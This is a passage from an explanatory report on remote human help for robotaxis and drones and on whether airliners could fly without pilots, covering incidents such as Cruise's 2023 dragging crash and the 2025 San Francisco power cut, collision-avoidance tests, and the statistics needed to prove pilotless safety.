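NHTSA is investigating separately. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will consider whether the car was cautious enough, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and will also examine Waymo's response after the impact. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause in this case either.

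A more serious crash in San Francisco shows why it matters who decides whether a car may move after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

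Pulling over was dangerous here, although it is normally a sensible thing for a robotaxi to do after a failure. The software pulled the car over without human approval. If the car had needed a person's permission to move, it would have stayed still while they checked the camera images, and they might have seen the woman. The wait would have blocked a lane for a minute or two. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

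People at Cruise did cause harm afterwards, by misreporting what had happened rather than by operating a car. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. They blocked junctions and emergency vehicles, and the mayor asked for them to be removed, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

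School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of cars were involved, while Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports nearly 1,600. Waymo's recall that month covered 3,067 cars in all its cities, so 1,600 separate cars would have been more than half of them. The larger figure may be a count of stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, these requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply. If 1,600 requests had reached 70 assistants at the same moment, and each took 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about 11 minutes.

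A human check meant to make the cars safer helped to block the streets. Many of the cars could probably have crossed junctions without one, as others did thousands of times that day. Waymo responded by giving the software more information about power cuts, so that it would need fewer checks. That should shorten the queue for checks in the next power cut, but it also means relying more on the software at junctions with no working lights, where a mistake could be worse than a delay.

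A stuck car can also take up the time of people who don't work for the company. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people in Austin's nightlife district, and a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The ambulance took another route. A police officer responding to the shooting got into the car and drove it into a parking garage about a minute and a half after arriving, according to The Texas Tribune. Emergency officials said the delay did not significantly affect their response.

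School Bus Fleet counts at least six similar cases in which emergency workers had to step in. In July, the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, Walford reports.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive its robotaxis, and some have crashed while doing so. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five crash reports that the company had filed with NHTSA in which a teleoperator was driving. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the teleoperator took control. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

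In one of these crashes, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential street in Houston. The teleoperator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford.

If the teleoperator had not taken over, the car would have stayed stuck in the dead end until a crew fetched it, but it would not have hit the stump. The crash was trivial, and Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving helps reduce the damage from such mistakes.

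The five crashes are about 12% of the 43 that Tesla had reported for its robotaxis by the end of September. Remote driving is supposed to be a last resort at very low speed, so it must account for much less than 12% of the distance. Tesla's teleoperators therefore almost certainly crash more often per mile than its software does. But they take over only where the software could not continue, and they often have to reverse or squeeze past something. A person sitting in the car might have hit a few things there too. To judge the teleoperators fairly, we would need to know how many times they freed a car without hitting anything, which Tesla has not published.

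Motorhead also found that none of the more than 2,700 reports filed by Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describe a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This is to be expected, because the companies' remote staff normally give advice and don't steer. Their advice could still have contributed to a crash. If an assistant gave a wrong answer and the car then hit something, the company could truthfully report that the software was driving.

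The reports are unreliable even about remote driving. In two of Tesla's five cases, the form did not list a remote operator, and only the written description showed that there was one. Tesla also reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. Anyone searching the database by category alone would miss those two crashes and might blame the software for the other three.

### Military drones

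Aviation has a much longer record of remote control, because the US military has flown large drones since the 1990s. Their early safety record was poor. *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (Whitlock, Washington Post, 2014) found that more than 400 large American military drones had been in major crashes since 2001.

The US Air Force measures safety by counting its most serious accidents, which kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause very expensive damage, for every 100,000 hours of flight:

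| Aircraft | Period | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | First dozen years | About 14 |
| Predator drone | 2009 to about 2013 | About 5 |
| Reaper drone, the Predator's larger successor | About 2009 to 2013 | About 3 |
| F-16 fighter, with a pilot on board | About 2009 to 2013 | About 2 |

The Reaper's serious accident rate fell by almost two-thirds as crews gained experience and the aircraft improved. It was then not far above that of a single-engine fighter. But at that rate, an airline with 300 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have a serious accident about every 11 days.

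Most of that gap has little to do with where the pilot sits. The Predator was a cheap aircraft with one engine and few backup systems. The Air Force often flew it over war zones, and a crash killed no one on board. Williams reviewed accidents to five types of military drone for the FAA in 2004 and found that human factors contributed to between 21% and 68% of them, depending on the type. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures were a more common cause than human error.

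The human errors were often related to remote control itself. Air Force crews landed the Predator by hand, using a nose camera with a narrow field of view and without feeling the aircraft move. The satellite link was too slow for this, so a second crew near the runway handled takeoff and landing by direct radio. The Army's version of the aircraft, the Gray Eagle, landed automatically, which was a better solution than having a remote crew land it.

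Losing the link to the aircraft was another danger. Whitlock found that the link had failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents examined. The lost link did not necessarily cause those crashes, since a failing aircraft can also lose its link. In September 2009 a Reaper stopped responding over Afghanistan and flew on towards the border, and the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down.

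In one civilian accident, a remote pilot brought down an aircraft that was flying normally. On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, the civilian name for the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the one beside it, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. Each console had a lever that adjusted the camera in one mode and controlled the engine's fuel in the other. The second console's lever was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot had skipped the checklist that would have made him match the two levers.

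The remote operator did not realise why the aircraft was losing height. He shut down the ground equipment so that the aircraft would follow its programmed plan for a lost link, but the plan began with a climb and the aircraft had no power. It crashed in the desert without hurting anyone.

If the pilot had left the frozen console alone, the aircraft would probably have started the same plan with a working engine. The design was as much to blame as the pilot, and an onboard cockpit could have had a badly designed lever too. But a pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine stop.

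Delivery drones are closer to what air-taxi companies plan, because they mostly fly themselves while people on the ground supervise. Zipline, one of the largest operators, says its drones have flown more than 100 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. But its drones are light and carry a parachute, which gives them a way to end a flight safely that passenger aircraft lack. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Both drones failed to avoid an obstacle, but the second collision was also a failure of supervision, because neither the software nor anyone on the ground diverted that drone in time.

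### The help that nobody records

Most of these cases are failures, as we would expect even if remote operators were very good at their jobs. A wrong answer in front of a school bus leads to a federal investigation, but nobody outside the company hears about it when a right answer keeps the car stopped for another 20 seconds. Holbrook found the same gap in aviation, where accident files leave out the mistakes that pilots catch.

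All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, though they could release the figures. Amy Witherite, the founder of a law firm, told School Bus Fleet that the public does not know how often a human has to "prevent a disaster". The secrecy makes it easy to suspect that this happens often, but that suspicion is probably exaggerated, because many requests are about things like whether a passenger has left the car.

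Some failures also go unrecorded. The Austin bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, and Koopman thinks that is the main reason most of the reports come from Austin. Elsewhere, a violation is recorded only if someone sees it. If remote operators gave one wrong answer in 1,000, Waymo's assisted stops in California would produce about 160 wrong answers a quarter, and most would go unnoticed because nothing was in the vehicle's way.

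To find out whether assistants make the cars safer, someone would have to take a random sample of requests and compare the assistant's answer with what the software would have done without it. Counting interventions would not be enough. Waymo may already have much of the necessary data, since its software often reaches an answer itself after requesting help. When the assistant and the software both reached an answer, an outside reviewer could watch the video and judge which was right.

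## Whether open air is easier to automate than city streets

Success in automating city driving implies that flight can be automated too only if flying is the easier task in every way that affects safety, including what happens when something breaks. Some people conclude that aircraft should be able to fly without pilots because Waymo's cars drive through dense cities with nobody at the wheel, and the sky has no cyclists or double-parked vans.

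### Traffic, speed and rules

The comparison is clearest between a robotaxi and an airliner in cruise:

| | Robotaxi on a city street | Airliner in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, most of whom send no signal | A few aircraft, nearly all of which transmit their height |
| Spacing | Often a few feet | Usually at least 1,000 feet vertically or several miles horizontally |
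| Closing speed | About 60 mph between two cars | About 1,100 mph between two jets |
| Who keeps order | Drivers, who often break the rules | Controllers, who assign heights and routes |
| Weather | The company can keep cars off the road | Ice or storms may appear hours after takeoff |
| Maps | Roadworks change them constantly | Routes and runways rarely change |
| Surprises | Frequent, and mostly outside the car | Rarer, and often inside the aircraft |

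Automation is easier for aircraft in most rows of the table. AVweb's *Autopilots*, an opinion piece from about 2016, argues that driving is far harder to automate than flying because cars travel so close together and nobody enforces a distance between them. An automatic landing also ends on a flat strip of concrete that the airport keeps clear.

Other road users are also harder to predict than other aircraft. Jack Langelaan, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, gives an example in an Aerospace America article by Hadhazy from about 2019. When a car rolls forward out of a car park, its driver may only want a better view of the road, or may be eating and about to pull out without looking. A person can often tell which by glancing at the driver. An aircraft's path is easier to predict because its type and the angle of its wings limit where it can go next.

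Aircraft's higher speeds don't cancel this advantage. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), a design for uncrewed aircraft, requires the system to detect aircraft that transmit their position from at least 20 nautical miles away. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 900 km/h, would take 74 seconds to cover that distance. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 60 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car reaches that spot in 1.4 seconds. Better sensors wouldn't help much, because the van blocks the view.

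Arne Stoschek, who worked on self-driving cars before joining Airbus, argues that aviation's rules give it a further advantage. In *The Unique Opportunity for Rapid Progress in Autonomy in Aviation vs. Automotive*, from Airbus' innovation centre Acubed, he says that aircraft form a global fleet under common rules. He adds that professional operators run them and controllers manage the traffic, whereas road safety depends on the separate decisions of millions of drivers.

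Collision figures support Stoschek. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. First, airspace rules separate traffic, for example by giving eastbound and westbound aircraft different heights. Controllers then keep aircraft apart, and onboard equipment warns pilots if both of these fail. Passenger and cargo jets now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. The rate is about 160 times higher in American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft and has about one collision in four million hours. These aircraft often fly near busy small airports, where pilots rely on their eyes and few have warning equipment. Much of the safety in the air therefore comes from the rules, controllers and equipment, not just from the size of the sky.

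Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the controls and airliners don't, although Stoschek's essay, from about 2022, also suggested that a lack of standards was holding self-driving cars back. An orderly environment evidently wasn't enough to put aviation ahead.

One reason is that pilots still intervene often. Pritchett, the former head of NASA's aviation safety programme, told Brinkmann that automation handles roughly 90% of the events on a typical passenger flight, but that pilots override it on 90% of flights. Waymo's remote staff help on about 4% of rides in California. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because flights are much longer and a pilot may step in when the automation would have handled the situation. But they suggest that even a routine flight involves more human judgement than one might expect in an empty sky.

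### Stopping and landing

Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer then at the University of Michigan, explained the main difference between cars and aircraft in Inside Science's *Will Passengers Ever Fly on Pilotless Planes?* (2017). A car can usually stop and wait for danger to pass, but an aircraft isn't safe until it has stopped on the ground. Atkins thought this could make a sudden problem much harder to handle in the air, though she didn't think it made automation impossible.

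A robotaxi's minimal risk condition is normally a stop. Waymo fits a second computer that runs all the time and can bring the car to a halt if the first one fails. It also fits backup brakes, steering and power, and sensors with overlapping views. Suppose one of those sensors fails at 30 mph. If the software takes half a second to detect the fault and then brakes gently, at 0.3 g, the sequence might be:

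| Time after the failure | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | The sensor stops sending data |
| 0.5 seconds | 22 feet | The software detects the fault and uses the other sensors |
| 5 seconds | 122 feet | The car has stopped in its lane, if it could not safely go on |
| About 30 seconds | Varies | The car has reached the kerb, if the other sensors were good enough |
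| Several minutes | None | Remote staff talk to the passenger and send a crew |

Waymo says the response depends on the type of road and the traffic, because some places are bad to stop in. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cites the San Francisco power cut, when cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith has pushed for four years for the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A proposed amendment to United Nations rules from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, because stopping in a junction reduces the danger without removing it.

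Suppose a twin-engined airliner gets an engine fire warning over an ocean, 800 nautical miles from the nearest suitable airport. It can fly at about 400 knots on one engine.

| Time after the warning | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|
| First minute | Identify the engine, shut it down and cut off its fuel |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Release the extinguishers, and check whether the warning clears |
| 2 to 10 minutes | Turn off the route and descend, because one engine can't hold the cruising height, while avoiding traffic below |
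| 10 minutes to 2 hours | Choose an airport and fly there, watching the fuel, the weather and the other engine |
| After 2 hours | Land on one engine, then decide whether passengers should use the slides |

The first two steps take about as long as they did for the crews in EASA's simulator. Software could probably do them faster, and airliners can fly safely on one engine. But an airliner's backup systems have to last for the rest of the flight, while Waymo's only have to last until the car has stopped safely. Here the aircraft has to keep working for two hours after the failure, about 1,400 times as long as the car.

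The hardest case is a fire warning that stays on after the crew has used both extinguishers. The engine may still be burning, or the fire may have damaged the sensor. Landing on the sea might be the least bad option if the wing is about to fail, but it would be a terrible mistake if the warning is false. A robotaxi with the same warning can stop and let its passengers out without first determining whether there is a fire.

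### Detecting other aircraft

Pilots must by law look out for other aircraft when visibility allows. An aircraft with nobody on board needs a substitute, called detect and avoid, which uses sensors to find other traffic and software to work out how to keep clear of it.

Airliners already automate part of collision avoidance. Their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with the transponders on other aircraft. It projects both flight paths in straight lines, and if they come too close, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their crews follow the instructions.

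Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance. They work backwards from the moment of collision, estimating the penalty for each possible manoeuvre at each earlier moment. A collision has a very large penalty and an unnecessary alert a small one, so the system waits when waiting is safe. In flight, the software looks up the current situation, allows for errors in the measured positions, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty.

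The calculation is well understood, so the weak point is the data that goes into it. In August 2025 Reliable Robotics tested a version of ACAS X on its Caravan at Hollister, California, under an FAA contract. A Cessna flew towards the Caravan on planned paths, and a remote pilot judged the system's advice. The pilot considered an alert necessary in 31 encounters:

- The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of them, inappropriate guidance in six and none in four.
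- The pilot rated the timing as right in 17, somewhat late in six and too late in eight.
- In one encounter, the guidance would have sent the Caravan towards high ground.

The company suspects that poor tracking of the Cessna's transponder was the cause. Most of the tracks didn't show which direction the other aircraft was in, and the distances were often wrong by thousands of feet. Engineers define a near collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so such large errors can make good advice impossible. The same software had given timely and appropriate guidance in earlier laboratory tests with simulated tracks.

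The ground radar also failed to detect a small drone about six nautical miles away, even when the drone carried a reflector that should have made it look as large as a light aircraft.

These results show that a sky with few aircraft is still difficult for software that can't reliably locate them. They don't give a failure rate for everyday flying, because the equipment was a prototype and the team designed the encounters to be difficult. The FAA wanted the data to help develop standards, and AIN's *Reliable Completes FAA Detect-and-avoid Flight Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that the data supports new standards for drones.

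### Understanding the controller

Controllers still direct most traffic by voice. A pilot repeats the important parts of each instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. Computers still struggle with plain speech on the radio, as Atkins expected, although they are improving.

In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) trained a language model to transcribe radio calls. The model got 1.18% of words wrong on clear recordings of simulated controllers, but 16.7% on real radio traffic from Czech airspace. At the higher rate, a twelve-word instruction would contain two errors on average. These errors might be harmful if they changed a runway number rather than a greeting.

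Chung also wanted software to check whether pilots had repeated instructions correctly. The paper cites an earlier study in which people judged this correctly 95.6% of the time and an automated system did so 59.9% of the time. Another team's system detected more than 80% of the errors.

Understanding an instruction is a separate problem from hearing it. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on 1,000 written messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi airport. Under the strictest scoring, a model had to identify the action and every critical detail, such as the aircraft and the taxiway. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.42 out of 1. The team added speech recognition only for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, and its score fell from 0.16 to zero.

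None of the models tested was trained for the task, and newer ones have since replaced them all, so the scores are a poor guide to what a purpose-built system could do now. The aircraft could also read instructions back, as human pilots do, which would give the controller a chance to catch its mistakes. But the controller would have more checking to do and might miss some of them.

Atkins suggested avoiding the problem by automating the controllers too and sending instructions over secure data links. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes early tests of language models in the controller's role, but still calls air traffic communication one of the most human-intensive parts of the system. Digital messages are closer to routine use. Boeing (2025) and United Airlines have tested an internet-based link between a 737, controllers and the airline. An aircraft without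 a pilot would not need to interpret speech if it received such messages. But pilots also learn about nearby traffic by listening to other crews on the same frequency, and the software would need another source for that information.

### Moving around the airport

Taxiing is the part of a flight most like driving in a city, because taxiways have junctions, service vehicles and people on foot. It is also where robotaxi technology should be most useful, because a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although it can't safely stay on a runway when another aircraft is about to land.

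Boeing has tested two taxiing systems with NASA (Boeing, 2025). Digital taxi replaces spoken directions with text and maps. Auto taxi combines those directions with sensor data to steer the aircraft from the gate to the runway, while the pilots monitor it throughout. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that the test aircraft was a Cessna Caravan and that the system relied on machine learning. In September 2026, AirPro News' *NASA Tests Runway Safety And Flight Routing Tech With FAA* reported that NASA had finished field tests of autonomous runway sensors and digital routing tools.

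Joby's Caravan also taxied automatically on its trip across the United States, so steering is no longer the main obstacle. Judging unfamiliar objects is harder. Parimal Kopardekar of NASA told Hadhazy that a person can easily tell a dry leaf on the runway from a rock. Robotaxis make similar judgements every day, but a car that mistakes a leaf for a rock loses only a few seconds, while an aircraft about to touch down would have to abandon the landing. An aircraft that mistook a rock for a leaf could wreck an engine.

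### Choosing where to land

Software is already good at some of the calculations for a diversion, and Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport for a small aircraft in an emergency. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) tested a planner for aircraft that have lost engine power, using a simulated Cessna 182 near Washington, D.C. The planner looks for a gliding path that avoids busy air routes and prohibited zones, and it can also avoid crowded areas on the ground. When it considered only the airspace, it took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop. By comparison, investigators allowed 35 seconds for the crew of US Airways flight 1549 to react.

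However, the planner assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one landing site, which Sullenberger doubted, so it plans a route to a runway without deciding whether to try. It also assumes a steady, known wind and uses past traffic instead of live positions.

Over an ocean there is more time to choose an airport, but there are also more factors to consider. A storm may be forecast at the nearest airport for when the aircraft arrives, while a farther one may have a better hospital nearby. In EASA's experiments, pilots overlooked a notice that an airport had closed. Software would have a clear advantage here, because it wouldn't miss the notice if it arrived in a form it could read. But the airport also has to suit an automatic landing. An Airbus engineer told Hadhazy that fewer than 100 airports worldwide had paid for the most precise type of radio landing system. Satellite navigation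 and cameras could widen the choice, but an airliner with no pilots would need one of these methods to work at every airport it might have to use.

### Airliners, cargo aircraft and air taxis

An airliner has the most orderly surroundings for most of its flight, but it also has the most people on board if something goes wrong. Other aircraft have a different balance between orderly surroundings and the number of people at risk.

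Small cargo aircraft often use quiet airports without controllers, so they depend more on systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. When Reliable Robotics first flew its Caravan with nobody on board, for about 12 minutes, observers on the ground helped watch the sky, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*. But the failure of a cargo aircraft puts fewer people at risk. In Acubed's *Autonomous Cars and Planes*, an investor and the head of Elroy Air both expected uncrewed aircraft to become autonomous first, partly because they carry cargo. The psychologist Stephen Rice told Inside Science that "people don't care if their Amazon package goes down somewhere in Alaska". A crash could still hurt people on the ground, so remote routes are a better place to start than cities.

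Open air makes automation much less easy for urban air taxis than for airliners. Pritchett points out that most airliner automation works at heights where there is almost nothing to hit, whereas air taxis will fly among birds, trees and kites. In 2022 she said that nobody had a way to test whether the technology could handle these hazards and prove it to the FAA. Air taxis will also take off and land far more often per flight hour than airliners, so they will spend more of their time in the difficult parts of a flight.

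Pritchett compares unregulated air taxis to 20 self-driving cars moving in random directions around a car park with no lines. Sensors to avoid other cars wouldn't be enough to prevent chaos, so the car park needs lanes and rules. Air taxis would likewise need set routes and heights, especially near airports, and agreed responses to emergencies. This qualifies Acubed's argument, because the system of routes and rules that airliners follow took decades to build and doesn't automatically extend to hundreds of small aircraft over a city. Even so, Pritchett thinks automated aircraft at low altitude may turn out safer than self-driving cars, which have to handle places like four-way stops.

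An air taxi that can land vertically has more places to land than an airliner, and it may be able to hover while it waits for a clear pad. That makes it more like a car, which can stop. But hovering drains the battery quickly, and in a crowded city the nearest open space may be full of people.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Software flying an airliner in cruise encounters situations it can't handle less often than software driving a robotaxi, but those situations cause less harm in a robotaxi. Which is easier to automate depends on whether "easier" means fewer such situations or less harm from them.

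A hypothetical example shows how much the likelihood of harm after a failure can matter. Suppose a robotaxi meets a situation it can't handle once every ten hours, and one in 100,000 of these situations seriously injures its passenger. That is one serious injury per million hours. Suppose an airliner without pilots meets such a situation only once in 100,000 hours, but half of these end in a crash that kills everyone. The airliner meets these situations 10,000 times less often than the car, but its passengers face a fatal crash once in 200,000 hours, five times the rate of serious injury in the car.

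Robotaxis are therefore good evidence that software can interpret a crowded scene, an ability that will help aircraft on taxiways and air taxis over cities. They are much weaker evidence that software could fly a damaged airliner for two hours, because a robotaxi in trouble can nearly always stop.

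## How much proof it would take to fly passengers without a pilot

Before an airline could fly passengers without a pilot, it would have to show that the aircraft was at least as safe as one with a crew. Waymo was able to show within a few years that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because human drivers have so many. Airline crews have so few accidents that an equally long record of flights without a pilot would be very weak evidence that they were as safe.

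### Deaths per mile, per hour and per trip

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles of driving, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). The rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November. But the second half of the year is usually deadlier, so the 2025 full-year rate is the better benchmark.

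For airline jets, Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives a ten-year average of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, or about one in 11 million. To convert this to hours and miles, we can use Boeing's count of 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, which puts the average flight at about 2.4 hours. NTSB figures for American airlines in 1992 imply an average speed of about 408 mph, which would make that flight about 960 miles long. For cars, we assume in the table that the average trip is ten miles at 30 mph.

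| Unit | American roads: one death in every | Airline jets worldwide: one fatal accident in every | How many times higher the road rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | 91 million miles | 10.7 billion miles | About 118 |
| Hour | 3 million hours | 26 million hours | About 9 |
| Trip | 9 million trips | 11 million flights | About 1.2 |

Jets look far safer than cars per mile but only slightly safer per trip, because the average flight is almost 100 times as long as the average drive. The two columns also measure different things. Most fatal car crashes kill one person, while the fatal jet accidents in Boeing's figures for the past decade killed an average of 36 people on board.

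The rate per mile suits a traveller deciding whether to drive or fly to the same place. Engineers use the rate per hour because equipment failures tend to increase with running time. The rate per flight is best for judging whether an aircraft needs pilots, because most of the danger comes near the ground. Boeing estimates that cruise takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight but accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes up 1% of the time and accounts for 35%. An aircraft on long routes looks safer per hour simply because it lands less often.

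Passengers may care more about their own chance of dying. IATA, the airlines' trade association, measures this by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so an accident that kills half of them counts as half an accident. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts this risk at 0.04 per million jet flights for 2021 to 2025, or one in 25 million, and at half that for IATA members. A better-known figure from IATA (2026), one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, is a higher rate than Airbus', partly because it includes propeller aircraft and the Air India crash.

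Human drivers have many crashes that don't kill anyone, so a robotaxi company can start by comparing its cars' rate of such crashes with theirs. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, about 70 times the number of deaths. Airline jets provide far fewer accidents to compare, with only about one of any kind per million flights. The most common in 2025 included tail strikes, where the tail scrapes the runway, and damage on the ground. A pilotless jet might avoid both and still fail to cope with an engine fire.

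### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean record proves. Suppose each flight has the same small chance, p, of a fatal accident. The chance of n flights in a row without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, we find the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

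By the rule of three, if there are no accidents in n flights, we can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below 3/n. Joby's 400 automated flights would have ruled out a fatal accident rate above one in 133 if they had taken place without a safety pilot. For the same reason, the Uber driver's 73 trips in Tempe could not rule out a dangerous mistake on one trip in 25.

The rule applies only if the trips are independent and the system stays the same throughout. It also covers only the conditions tested, so a million flights in good weather would not show how an aircraft handles ice.

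### RAND's 275 million miles

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) applied this reasoning to cars. It estimated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as reliable as human drivers, who had about one death per 100 million miles. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

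At the time, this seemed to make a road test impractical. The most that any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016), and RAND urged the industry to find other ways to assess safety. With the 2025 death rate, the requirement is almost the same:

3 ÷ (1.10 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 209 times the 2016 record. At February's pace of four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. RAND's arithmetic was right, but a large commercial fleet can now drive 275 million miles in less than 16 months.

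Waymo has still not passed RAND's test, because its cars have been in at least one fatal crash, though they were not at fault in that one. Each fatal crash increases the mileage needed. The mileage also depends on which human rate is used for comparison. RAND used deaths per mile, but Waymo's record counts fatal crashes involving its cars, so the matching human figure is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's rate of about one fatal crash every 45 million miles.

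| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to match one per 91 million miles | Miles needed to match one per 45 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 213 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 283 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 349 million |

On the fairer benchmark, in the last column, Waymo has driven enough miles to pass the test if its cars have been in only one fatal crash, but not quite enough if they have been in two. Its published figures are consistent with up to three. At its current pace, Waymo could pass within months if its cars are in no more fatal crashes.

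### A year of the world's jet flights

A fleet of pilotless jets would cover the same 271.3 million miles in about 280,000 flights of average length. If none had a fatal accident, this would show only that the fatal accident rate was below one in 94,000 flights, a limit almost 120 times the rate for today's jets.

To match today's jets, the fleet would need far more flights:

3 ÷ (0.09 per million flights) ≈ 33 million flights

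That is about as many flights as all the world's airline jets made in 2025. A trial fleet of 100 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would make 182,500 flights a year and need 183 years. The table gives the requirement for several standards:

| Standard to match | Rate per million flights | Flights needed with no such accident | Years for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet accidents of any kind | 0.98 | 3.1 million | 17 |
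| Passenger's risk of death on larger propeller airliners | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 21 |
| Fatal accidents, all jets | 0.09 | 33 million | 183 |
| Fatal accidents, newest generation of jets | 0.04 | 75 million | 411 |

The bottom row is arguably the fairest standard, since a new pilotless jet would compete with new jets that have pilots. The propeller figure, from IATA, covers the whole world, including regions where flying is much more dangerous than in the United States. A manufacturer could meet the propeller standard sooner, but passengers might not accept it.

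Proving that a pilotless fleet is safe would be even harder than these totals suggest. A fleet exactly as safe as today's jets would average three fatal accidents in 33 million flights, with only a 5% chance of having none. It would have to be more than four times as safe as today's jets to have an even chance of completing that many flights without a fatal accident. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was large enough to detect quickly, but a pilotless airliner that was only slightly safer than a crewed one would need many more flights to prove it.

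The design would also have to stay the same for the whole test. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, which makes sense for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. But the total doesn't show that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones. No airline would fly the same software for 183 years, and every major change would make the old flights weaker evidence of the new aircraft's safety.

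Cargo flights could provide some of the evidence without risking passengers. A fleet of 1,000 cargo aircraft, each making five flights a day, would take about 18 years to reach 33 million flights. But records from small cargo aircraft on short routes would be weak evidence of how safely a large jet would fly over an ocean.

There is also less reason to hurry in the air than on the road. RAND notes that allowing imperfect driverless cars onto the road early might save more lives overall, because the cars could improve faster. It also notes that a public backlash could end the effort. If driverless cars cut American road deaths by a tenth, they would save about 3,700 people a year. Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board airline jets worldwide over the past ten years, or about 110 a year. That total leaves out deliberate crashes and Air India 171, but waiting for better evidence would still mean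 far fewer preventable deaths in aviation than on the road.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators have always required more than test flights to prove that an aircraft is safe. American and European rules require engineers to list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and to rank each by its consequences. A "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must be expected to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. EASA applies the same target to air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

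The standard comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each to happen once per billion hours.

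No test could confirm this directly. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 38 years of flying by all the world's jets. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the parts. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

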